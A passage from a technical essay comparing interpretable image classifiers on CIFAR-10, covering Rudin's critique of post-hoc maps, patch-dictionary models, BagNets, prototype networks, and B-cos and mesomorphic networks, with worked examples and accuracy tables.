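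The first premise fits explanations of this kind, which imitate the model's output, better than it fits attribution maps. "Covering the face lowers the cat logit by 1.5" is a statement about the network, and it can be exactly true. Rudin makes a good objection to maps, but it is that they leave out too much, not that they are wrong. She shows a photograph of a husky with two similar-looking maps, one of the evidence for "husky" and the other of the evidence for "flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

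The second premise uses "equal" to mean both giving the same outputs as the model and doing the same computation. An explanation may do the first without the second. If somebody found a short, readable program that matched a ResNet on every image, Rudin would be right that people should use it instead of the ResNet. The program would not be wrong as an explanation, but it might not explain how the ResNet itself works.

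The third premise does not account for explanations that are deliberately incomplete. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network accounts for almost all of the network's behaviour without replacing it. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues are exact to within a stated tolerance, but only over a stated set of images. In such cases a user can also tell whether a new input is covered, which answers the fourth step. Ordinary attribution maps have no stated limits of this kind, so the fourth step applies fully to them.

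The argument fails if taken literally, because an explanation can be partial without being false. But a weaker version seems right, namely that an explanation of a standard network will usually be wrong about some images if it covers all of them and is short enough to read. For example, the solution to Casper's digit challenge disagreed with the network on 3.8% of images.

Rudin's practical advice also depends on the premise that a transparent model can be about as accurate as the network it replaces. She makes a strong case for this where the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, but pixels are not meaningful in this way. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical examples from each class, which still rely on an ordinary convolutional network to judge similarity. On CIFAR-10, the alternative is a standard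 network with about 94% accuracy, along with rough maps that take almost no computation and local proofs that take an hour each.

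## Decisions as sums of evidence from image patches

The simplest transparent design is the block model described earlier, which adds up separate scores for the blocks, or patches, of an image. If $p_i$ is patch number $i$ and $s_c(p_i)$ is its score for class $c$, the logit is

$$\ell_c(x)=\sum_i s_c(p_i)$$

Suppose a model that knows only cats and dogs receives a photograph of the tabby in three patches:

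| Patch | Cat score | Dog score | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.1 | 0.9 | +1.2 |
| Flank | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Grass | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 |

The model predicts "cat" over "dog" by a margin of 0.7, which is exactly the sum of the patch contributions in the last column. The face favours "cat" by 1.2, while the flank and the grass both favour "dog". Each patch multiplies the odds of cat against dog, by about 3.3 for the face, 0.82 for the flank and 0.74 for the grass, which gives odds of about 2 to 1.

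A reader can also work out how a change to the image would affect the margin. Without the face, the margin would be −0.5 and the classifier would answer "dog". If carpet replaced the grass and scored 0.3 for cat and 0 for dog, the margin would rise to 1.3.

Some standard networks can also produce what look like patch scores. A vision transformer keeps a vector for each patch, but it usually predicts the class from one additional vector, the class token. Applying the same final step to the patch vectors gives a score for each patch. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that, in a theoretical version of such a network, changing a single number can make these scores favour the object, favour the background, or become nearly equal everywhere, without changing the class logits. This can't happen in an additive model, because the logit is the sum of the patch scores.

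### The classic pipeline

Additive models differ mainly in how they score a patch. An approach from before deep learning took over compares each patch with a dictionary, which is a stored collection of other patches. The clustering method that led on CIFAR-10 in 2011 belongs to this family. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, reduced the approach to a few plain steps:

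1. Take every 6-by-6 patch of the image. There are 27 × 27 = 729 overlapping patches, each with 108 numbers.
2. Whiten the patches, which means rescaling them so that they vary about equally in every direction.
3. Build the dictionary by sampling patches at random from the training images and whitening them too. Add the negative of each one, so that a light-to-dark edge also covers dark-to-light.
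4. Encode each image patch by marking the nearest 40% of dictionary entries with a 1 and the rest with a 0.
5. Pool the codes by averaging them over overlapping regions of the image.
6. Feed the results to a linear classifier, the only part that needs training on the class labels.

Whitening matters because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the plain distance between two patches mostly reflects overall brightness. For example, if the two pixels in a patch each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the direction in which both brighten has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which one brightens while the other darkens has a variance of 0.1. Whitening divides the values along each direction by the square root of its variance, so an edge between the two pixels counts over four times as much, relative to brightness, as it did before.

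For a patch $p_i$ and a dictionary entry $d$, both whitened, the code is

$$\phi_{d,i}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|p_i-d\|\le\tau_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the distance that lets in exactly the nearest 40%. Everything after this step is linear, so the logit still splits exactly into patch contributions:

$$\ell_c(x)=b_c+\sum_i\sum_d w_{c,d}(i)\,\phi_{d,i}$$

The weight $w_{c,d}(i)$ can depend on which region the patch is in, so a patch of blue may count towards "airplane" at the top of the image and towards "ship" at the bottom. The patches also overlap. A pixel away from the border belongs to 36 of them, so changing that pixel can alter 36 contributions.

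### What a patch dictionary achieves on CIFAR-10

Thiry and colleagues measured these accuracies themselves:

| Dictionary and classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,048 patches, linear | 82.5% |
| 10,000 patches, linear | 85.6% |
| 60,000 patches, linear | 86.7% |
| 60,000 patches, linear, graded codes instead of 0 or 1 | 86.9% |
| Patch codes with a small non-linear classifier | 88.5% |

They also quote earlier results. Adam Coates and colleagues reached 68.6% in 2011 with 1,000 patches and a yes/no code, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reached 85.6% with 200,000 patches. The newer method matches that accuracy with a twentieth of the patches. A method based on wavelets, which are fixed mathematical patterns rather than samples from photographs, reached 82.2%.

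The best linear version is therefore about five points below a ResNet-20. The non-linear classifier recovers 1.6 of those points, but it applies a ReLU after mixing neighbouring regions, so the logit no longer splits into patch contributions. Some other settings also changed, so 1.6 points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by keeping the exact split.

Larger dictionaries help less and less. Going from 2,048 patches to 10,000 adds 3.1 points, and going from 10,000 to 60,000 adds 1.1.

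Surprisingly, training the dictionary barely helps. When Thiry and colleagues trained the 2,048-patch model end to end, including the dictionary entries, its accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, less than the usual variation between training runs. Random sampling may work this well because small patches vary in relatively few independent ways. By one estimate, the number of these ways for whitened patches is only about a tenth of the number of values in each patch, so a few thousand samples can cover them fairly well.

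The result applies to a fixed dictionary. *Pre-Warm* (2026) found no significant gain on CIFAR-10 from copying random patches into a network's first layer before training, but filters built from the main directions in which patches vary did help.

Sampled entries aid transparency because each one is a real fragment of a training photograph that anyone can look up. However, when Thiry and colleagues replaced the sampled patches with random noise, accuracy fell by 8.1 points but was still 78.6%. Using patches from ImageNet lowered it by only 0.4 points in the 2,048-patch model. Much of the method's accuracy apparently comes from having many varied reference points, whatever they look like, so knowing that a patch resembles entry 1,207 may not mean much to a person.

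The model is also large. Even in the smallest version, each patch matches at least 820 entries, so its contribution is a sum of hundreds of weights. This makes each patch's contribution hard to read, although the sum over patches is easy to read. The classifier first condenses the codes into 128 values per region, which takes at least 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 weights, almost as many as a whole ResNet-20 has. With 60,000 patches, this step needs at least 7.7 million weights.

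### BagNets, where a deep network scores each patch

BagNets have no dictionary and score the patches with a deep network. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, started from a 50-layer ResNet and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cover only one position and so don't widen the area of the image that each feature depends on. Each final feature vector then depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. A linear classifier turns each vector into class scores, which the model averages over the image.

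BagNets' ImageNet results are now dated. Their top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. The first figure is about the same as that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Older methods based on counting local features had reached at most 75%.

Because the model averages separate scores, changes to distant parts of an image have independent effects. If $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ are changes to places further apart than the width of a patch, then

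$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

Because the model adds up evidence from separate patches, it cannot check whether a frame connects the wheels of a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would therefore give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

They tested whether standard networks behave similarly by masking patches one at a time, then all together, and comparing the effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. An additive model may be closer to some standard networks than expected, but the most accurate networks seem to benefit from combining distant parts.

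BagNets are a hard case because, as with the block model, the sum is transparent but does not explain the neural network scores being added. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for the way the model combines evidence from patches. To find out what the scores respond to, they collected the highest-scoring patches for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed the fingers of the people holding it, the shortcut mentioned earlier. The model also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of sliced cucumber.

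Looking at top-scoring patches is a post-hoc explanation on a smaller scale, with the usual risk that people see a pattern the network does not use. The smaller scale is an advantage because the search for sufficient pixels described earlier would take 3,321 network runs on a 9-by-9 patch, compared with 524,800 on a whole CIFAR-10 image.

Comparing the dictionary method with the BagNet gives a rough measure of what the deep scorer adds. On ImageNet, Thiry and colleagues reached 62.1% top-5 accuracy with 2,048 patches and a small non-linear classifier, while the BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0%. Thiry and colleagues used much smaller images, 64 pixels wide instead of 224, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

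BagNets do not transfer directly to CIFAR-10. A 33-pixel patch is larger than the whole image, so the sum would have only one term and explain nothing. A 17-pixel patch covers 28% of the image, and a 9-pixel patch covers 8%. The design is still used where images are large and location matters. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), for example, scores patches of chest X-rays separately and averages their logits, which shows doctors which patches count for or against a finding.

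### Prototype models

For images, Rudin recommends networks called prototype models, which compare regions of an image with stored training examples. The best known is ProtoPNet, which she and her colleagues introduced in 2019 under the motto "this looks like that".

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works. An ordinary network, often pretrained, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $z_l$, one per region. The model compares every region with every prototype $p_j$ and keeps only the best match:

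$$a_j=\max_l\,\log\frac{\|z_l-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z_l-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

If the constant $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from prototypes rather than patches.

Training first pulls the regions of each image towards prototypes of its own class and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real training image of its class, so the prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the sum.

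ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes that matched best. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate with penguins how this can mislead. Their imaginary model has five prototypes:

| Prototype | Match score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
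| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the model displays only its best match, the explanation is "royal penguin, because of the royal beak". Now suppose another image scores 6 and 7 on the two emperor prototypes and the same as before on the other three. The best match is still the royal beak, with a score of 8, so the model would display the same match even though the totals are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal and the answer is "emperor".

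Soria and colleagues therefore add prototypes to the explanation, from the best match down, until it guarantees the answer. Any prototype left out must score between zero and the lowest score shown. In the example, two prototypes are enough. The royal beak scores 8 and the neck patch 3, so each of the other three can score at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor's beak and the back-and-belly prototype each score 3 and the crest scores 0, and "royal" still wins by 14.

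Their ProtoPNet started with ten prototypes per class and reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A guaranteed explanation needed 41.4 prototypes on average, 36.9 when the model was right and 61.9 when it was wrong. The ten best matches alone are usually too few to guarantee the model's decision.

A more compact version uses the distances between prototypes. If an image is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the image must be between 4 and 6 from B. With such bounds, 8.7 distances were enough on average. The list would fit beside a photograph, but checking it requires a table of the distances between all the prototypes, so it suits a computer better than a person.

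A different design may also help. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to PIP-Net, a prototype model in which most weights are zero and none are negative. With the best method for each dataset, guaranteed explanations contained on average 18 prototypes for birds, 30 for pets and 103 for flowers, compared with 314, 99 and 199 for ProtoPNet. This is a clear improvement, though 18 similarities are still a lot to look through.

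### Why prototype models favour larger images

Most tests of prototype models use photographs of birds, cars, pets or flowers. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), a new design from August 2026, reports results on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. The usual bird dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species and marks the location of parts such as the beak and wings, so researchers can check whether a prototype matches a single part. CIFAR-10 has no such labels, and matching parts seldom line up across its images.

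Resolution is an even more basic problem. In the experiments of Soria and colleagues, the network produced a 7-by-7 grid of regions for images of birds, cars and pets, but only one region for CIFAR-10 images, so its explanations there compared whole photographs rather than parts of them.

The most recent comparison on CIFAR-10 is in *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026). They trained four existing prototype models and their own, then compared each test image with its best-matching prototype using LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. Lower values are better.

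| Model | Accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE | 81.59% | 0.750 |
| ProtoPNet | 94.30% | 0.695 |
| ProtoViT | 97.63% | 0.626 |
| ProtoPFormer | 97.85% | 0.623 |
| Engram Memory Network | 96.39% | 0.538 |

These high accuracies don't show that prototypes beat a ResNet-20. Kim and Ha's network started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, so it should be compared with the large pretrained systems that reach 99.6%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the underlying network and the training. ProtoPNet scores 94.30% here but 83% in the experiments of Soria and colleagues, although the basic design is the same.

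The Engram Memory Network stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images with their labels. It compares a new image with all of them, gives each a share of the influence, and refines these shares over 24 rounds. The class scores come from the stored images' labels, weighted by these shares, so the model is a refined nearest-neighbour classifier. As an explanation, it shows the three images with the largest shares.

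In a separate set of runs, increasing the number of stored images from 200 to 5,000 left accuracy at about 96.7%, but the displayed images looked more like the test image. The training term that keeps explanations short by concentrating influence on about three images lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points; without it, accuracy was 97.37%.

### Whether people see the same likeness

A prototype explanation works only if the reader can see why the two pictures are alike. However, the model compares feature vectors, and a deep network can give two images similar vectors for reasons that are invisible in the pictures. Brendel and Bethge raised this objection in a footnote to the BagNet paper. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, then showed that specially designed noise or JPEG compression artifacts could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons.

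Human ratings support the same conclusion. *HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate how similar image regions were to the prototypes the model had matched them to. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. The study also found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet, but its p-values suggest that this test used only about ten data points, too few to rule out a relationship.

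Something similar probably happens on CIFAR-10. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) extracted recurring visual patterns from an ordinary ResNet-50 after training. The pattern most responsible for confusing cats with dogs was an edge between black and orange areas. A prototype model might match an orange cat to an orange dog because of the same kind of edge, while a person looking at the two photographs would probably assume that the model had matched the animals' faces.

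Defenders of prototype models reply that this is a fault of particular models and that better training can fix it. PIP-Net adds a training stage meant to make each prototype respond to the same part in different images. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Splitting ten of them raised their purity, a measure of how consistently a prototype matches one part, from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. ProtoPNet's purity is 0.44.

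Another common fault is that prototypes repeat each other. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) give an example in which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a bird species fall on nearly identical wing patterns. Their model assigns each prototype of a class to a separate part of the network, and its prototypes cover more of the bird.

These replies are fairly convincing for birds, where part labels can show that a prototype consistently lands on the same part. But consistency doesn't fully settle the objection, because a prototype that always lands on the wing may respond to its colour, shape or texture, and the picture alone isn't enough to tell which.

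For images as small as those in CIFAR-10, the evidence is thinner. Kim and Ha acknowledge that they did not test their explanations on people, and LPIPS relies on the features of a neural network. Their most informative test uses CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. They trained models to recognise only the groups, then checked whether the best-matching prototype came from the same hidden class as the test image, for example an oak for an oak rather than another tree. This happened 39.9% of the time for their Engram Memory Network and 19.5% for ProtoPFormer. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%, but a model that always found the right group and then picked an example from it at random would score 20%. By that standard, ProtoPFormer does no better than chance at matching classes within a group. The Engram Memory Network does better, but about 60% of its best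 matches still come from the wrong class.

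## Decisions as one exact linear map per image

A sum of patch scores is easy to check, but it cannot depend on whether the tabby's ears sit above its muzzle. Some networks avoid this restriction and still split every logit exactly. For each image $x$ they produce a matrix $W(x)$, and the ten logits equal that matrix times the image:

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x$$

The ten weight pictures change with the photograph, unlike those of a purely linear model, so a pixel's weight can depend on the rest of the image. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) call this property dynamic linearity in *B-cos GNNs*. Multiplying each weight in the cat picture by the matching pixel value gives a contribution map, whose entries add up to the cat logit.

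### ReLU networks come close

Applying ReLU is the same as multiplying each positive response by 1 and each negative one by 0. For a given image these ones and zeros are fixed. If $D_j(x)$ is the diagonal matrix that holds them for layer $j$, a network without biases computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1\,x$$

and everything to the left of $x$ multiplies out to a single matrix. Pooling doesn't change this. Averaging is already linear, and max-pooling amounts to a row with a single 1 that picks out the largest response. ARC's wedge-by-wedge analysis of its ten-parameter network relied on the same fact.

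The matrix also takes little computation. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the ones and zeros unchanged, so $W(x)$ is the gradient of the logits, and one backward pass gives the row for a class.

Most real networks, however, have biases, which change the formula to $W(x)x+b(x)$. For a clear ear on bright grass, the earlier toy cat score, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x_1)+0.1\,x_2$, has a weight of 0 on the ear, a weight of 0.1 on the grass, and a bias of 1. The contribution map accounts for only 0.1 of the total score of 1.1 and leaves out the part that the ear produced.

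Removing the biases can reduce accuracy. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared standard ImageNet networks trained with and without them. The reported figures imply that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.4% for a ResNet-18, but from 77.4% to 70.1% for a ResNet-101.

Even without biases, the matrix is usually hard to read. A linear classifier's weights show what separates the classes, which may look nothing like the classes themselves. Suppose a cat brightens pixel 1 by an amount $s$, while the lighting brightens pixels 1 and 2 by $d$. The pixel values are $s+d$ and $d$, so weights of 1 and −1 isolate the cat's contribution, $s$. Pixel 2 gets a negative weight although no part of the cat appears there. The weight is correct because it cancels the lighting, but in a photograph with 3,072 values, many such corrections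 together look like noise.

### The B-cos unit

The weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes can also be written as

$$w^{\top}x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ and $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Long weights can therefore produce a large output even for an input that matches them poorly.

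Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the unit to prevent this. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w=w/\|w\|$, and multiplies the linear output by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\;\cdot\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$$

The designer chooses $B$. Setting it to 1 gives a plain linear unit, and higher values shrink the output more when the input and weights are poorly aligned.

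For the input $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $B=2$, two different units respond as follows:

| Weights | Linear output | cos(x, w) | B-cos output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the unit outputs 5, the maximum for weights of length 1. With the weights (1, 0), which point in a different direction, the unit loses 40% of its linear output. It would lose more than half with $B=2.5$.

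The cosine factor multiplies the weights, as ReLU's ones and zeros do, but it can take any value between 0 and 1. In this example, it turns the weights (1, 0) into effective weights of (0.6, 0) and leaves the weights (0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

Effective weights also carry through several layers. Suppose the two outputs, 1.8 and 5, go into another unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). Its linear output is 5.08 and its cosine is about 0.956, so it outputs 4.86. Substituting the effective weights of the earlier layer gives its weights on the original input:

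$$0.956\times\big[0.6\,(0.6,\,0)+0.8\,(0.6,\,0.8)\big]\approx(0.803,\;0.612)$$

Multiplying these by the input (3, 4) gives contributions of 2.41 and 2.45, which add up to 4.86. A full B-cos network works the same way, using the product of one such matrix per layer. It needs no ReLU, because a B-cos unit with $B$ above 1 is already nonlinear.

The sum stays exact only if no layer adds a constant. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale responses to a standard range and usually add a learned constant. When Böhle and colleagues kept these constants in ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, the most common type, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits. The contribution map of such a network would leave out most of the reason for choosing "cat" over "dog". The B-cos convolutional networks therefore have no learned biases. Training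 adds the same fixed constant to every class's logit before turning it into a probability, but this cannot change which class scores highest.

### Why training makes the map look like the object

Böhle and colleagues train the network with a separate yes/no classification loss for each class. This loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct class rises. An ordinary unit can raise its output by increasing the size of its weight vector, but a B-cos unit can only do so by aligning its weight vector more closely with the input. The network reaches its highest possible output only when the units in every layer align with their inputs. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in photographs of the class.

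Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that separates a cluster of red points from another cluster. With $B=1$, the best weights change when the other cluster moves, even though the red points don't. With a high $B$, the best weights point at the red cluster in both cases. They then show what one class looks like, which is what a reader wants from a picture of the weights, rather than how the two classes differ.

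The network also takes six values per pixel, the usual red, green and blue plus 1 minus each of them. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could contribute nothing. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, so a black cat gets no credit. With six values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 6,144 numbers, and $W(x)$ has 61,440 entries.

Böhle and colleagues also use the six values to display a row of the matrix in colour. If a pixel's weights are 0.9 for red and 0.1 for "1 minus red", they draw it with a red value of 0.9. A longer weight vector makes the pixel more opaque. On ImageNet, the pictures show recognisable owls and school buses on a white background, drawn from the weights rather than cut out of the photograph. The full contribution map is exact, but these pictures leave out every pixel whose total contribution is negative, so they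 show only the evidence in favour.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network of Böhle and colleagues has nine convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, followed by global pooling. In most versions, each unit consists of two B-cos units and passes only the larger output to the next layer. This arrangement, called MaxOut, keeps the output exactly linear for each image.

| Network | B | Accuracy |
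|---|---|---|
| B-cos with MaxOut | 1.00 | 93.5% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 1.25 | 93.8% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 1.50 | 93.7% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 1.75 | 93.7% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 2.00 | 93.2% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 2.25 | 92.6% |
| B-cos with MaxOut | 2.50 | 92.4% |
| B-cos without MaxOut | 2.00 | 91.5% |
| ResNet-20 | – | 91.2% |
| ResNet-56 | – | 93.0% |

The differences between $B=1.25$ and $B=1.75$ are too small to mean anything, given how much accuracy varies between training runs. The drop to 92.4% at $B=2.5$ is probably real. The most informative comparison in the table is between $B=1$, which is an ordinary piecewise linear network, and $B=2$, which is about 0.3 points less accurate. That gap is much smaller than the five points between the best linear patch dictionary and a ResNet-20.

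MaxOut adds 1.7 points at $B=2$, but it also doubles the number of weights. Böhle and colleagues measured how much of the gain comes from size on ImageNet. A standard DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 7.9 million parameters, reached 74.4%. The B-cos version reached 74.3% with MaxOut and 15.8 million parameters, 73.2% with MaxOut at about the standard size, and 72.6% without MaxOut. At equal size, the B-cos version was therefore between one and two points less accurate than the standard network. It was also up to 60% slower in training and prediction, which matters little for CIFAR-10.

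### Testing the maps on a grid of images

To check the maps against a partly known answer, Böhle and colleagues use the grid pointing game. They paste nine test images of different classes into a 3-by-3 grid and run the network on the whole grid. This is possible because filters can slide over an image of any size. For each of the nine classes they compute a contribution map $s$ and measure the share of positive credit that falls in the right cell:

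$$\text{score}_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{cell }c}\max(0,s_i)}{\sum_i\max(0,s_i)}$$

A map that spread its credit evenly would score about 11%. The test uses 500 grids built from images that the network classifies correctly with the most confidence.

On CIFAR-10, scores rose significantly as $B$ increased. All these networks, including the one with $B=1$, have equally exact maps, so the rise is strong evidence that alignment matters more than exactness for making a map readable.

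Böhle and colleagues compared the built-in maps with post-hoc methods on ImageNet networks, which use larger images. The table shows integrated gradients applied to both the B-cos network and its standard counterpart.

| Design | B-cos accuracy | Change from standard | Score of built-in map | Integrated gradients, B-cos network | Integrated gradients, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | −1.4 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
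| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

Grad-CAM scored well and was a stronger competitor than integrated gradients, but it still did worse than the built-in maps, varied more from image to image, and produced coarser maps. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design, has the weakest results in the table for both accuracy and localisation. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the standard version's training, so some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable.

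A low score on this test can reflect a fault in the network rather than in the map. If the ship in one cell contains a patch of blue that raises the airplane logit, an exact map has to show it, and the score goes down. The test also doesn't show whether the network used a cat's face or the carpet, because both are in the same cell. This is a serious gap for CIFAR-10, since many of the doubts about its classifiers concern backgrounds and scattered pixels within a single photograph.

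Medical images allow a harder test, because doctors have marked where the disease is. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports that more of the credit fell in the marked regions with B-cos maps than with Grad-CAM or a related method. The B-cos maps first had grid-like artefacts, caused by how the network shrinks its feature maps, and the researchers had to add blurring steps to the network to remove them.

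### When another network writes the weights

An exact sum can still explain almost nothing. For any classifier at all, and any image that isn't entirely zero, one can define

$$W(x)=\frac{f(x)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives $f(x)$ exactly. But the map it produces divides each logit among the pixels in proportion to their squared values, so every class gets the same picture apart from its scale. The usefulness of an exact map therefore depends on how the network arrives at its matrix.

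In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) train a deep network that outputs the weights of a new linear model for each input. They designed it mainly for tables of data such as medical or financial records, but they also tried it on CIFAR-10. There, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet takes the photograph as input and outputs 30,720 weights, one for each pairing of colour value and class. To get the logit for a class, the program multiplies each colour value in the photograph by its weight for that class and adds up the products.

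The design averaged 87.49% accuracy over five training runs, compared with 88.76% for a plain ResNet-50 trained the same way. The difference was not statistically significant, since results varied by more than 1.5 points between runs. Both figures are low for a pretrained network of this size and below what a ResNet-20 reaches without pretraining, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate the design could be.

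The final sum is as exact as that of a B-cos network, and anyone can check it. But Kadra and colleagues call the network that generates the weights "non-interpretable". That network, a ResNet-50, could recognise the tabby by its face and still generate weights that attribute the decision to other pixels. To produce a cat logit of 4, it could give one grass pixel with a value of 0.5 a weight of 8 and all other pixels a weight of zero. The map would be exact but would attribute the whole decision to the grass.

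Training adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which discourages needless credit but doesn't direct it to the relevant pixels. For a given logit, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the pixel with the largest value, whatever that pixel shows. In practice the network doesn't concentrate its weights that much. Kadra and colleagues show selected images on which the large weights fall on descriptive parts of the object, and they compare these by eye with the maps of three gradient-based methods. The same kind of evidence misled people about guided backpropagation. Planting a coloured square in the training images, as in the cats-and-dogs experiment, would be a much better test.

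The evidence is somewhat better for tabular data. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the linear model generated for one point also correctly classified 84% of a small set of neighbouring points and 77% of a much larger set, so the generated weights describe something about the surrounding region and not just a single point. It is unclear whether this holds for photographs.

### How far the objection applies to B-cos networks

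A B-cos network also computes its matrix with a deep network. The cosine factors in its ninth layer depend on the eight layers before it, so a reader who sees a large weight on the tabby's ear still doesn't know why those factors are high.

The map is computed with the cosine held fixed, so it doesn't show how an input value affects the output by changing the cosine. In the same small unit, with input (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), the output was 1.8, and the map attributes all of it to the first value. Yet setting the second value to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. In a patch model, by contrast, a reader can subtract a patch's score to find what the network would output without that patch.

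The same output can have two different exact maps. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give this unit's inputs credits of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 and do reflect that the second value lowers the output. Both methods also divide up the whole nine-layer network's logits exactly but differently, so adding up correctly is no reason to prefer the built-in map.

Alignment reduces the disagreement between the two methods. When input and weights point in exactly the same direction, as with (0.6, 0.8), the methods give identical credits. The closer training brings a network to this state, the less the choice of map matters. The large gaps between the two methods in the grid test suggest that real networks are only partly aligned.

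B-cos networks also have much less freedom than mesomorphic ones. They can't set the matrix's 30,720 entries arbitrarily, because the matrix is a product of stored weights that are the same for every image, and the cosine factors can only shrink those weights. To put a large weight on a grass pixel, the network needs a chain of units that respond to what is there.

Every unit inside the network also has its own exact map, so a reader can see what made a particular factor high. Böhle and colleagues inspected a middle layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet this way and found units that respond to wheels, faces and eyes in different colours, sizes and poses. They confirmed the descriptions of five units by looking at 100 images for each. Another unit responded to watermarks and other text. The 500 photographs that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so the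 text helps predict the label, a shortcut that a developer would want to know about. The inner units of the mesomorphic ResNet-50 can't be inspected this way because they have no exact maps unless someone removes the network's biases.

Böhle and colleagues found that the remaining freedom still let some of their ImageNet networks use the edges of the image as a substitute for biases. A B-cos ResNet-18 gave every class a large positive contribution from the top edge, then used features of the object to subtract from the wrong classes. The maps therefore highlighted the edge in every photograph, even though they were exact. This probably happened because training required strongly negative logits for all classes but one. When they raised the target probability for the wrong classes from 0 to 0.001, which a logit near zero already satisfies, the maps concentrated on the objects.

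I would not call this a fatal flaw, since the maps revealed the behaviour as soon as someone looked at them.

 A mesomorphic network could misplace its credit in the same way without leaving any trace in the sum.

### B-cos networks since 2022

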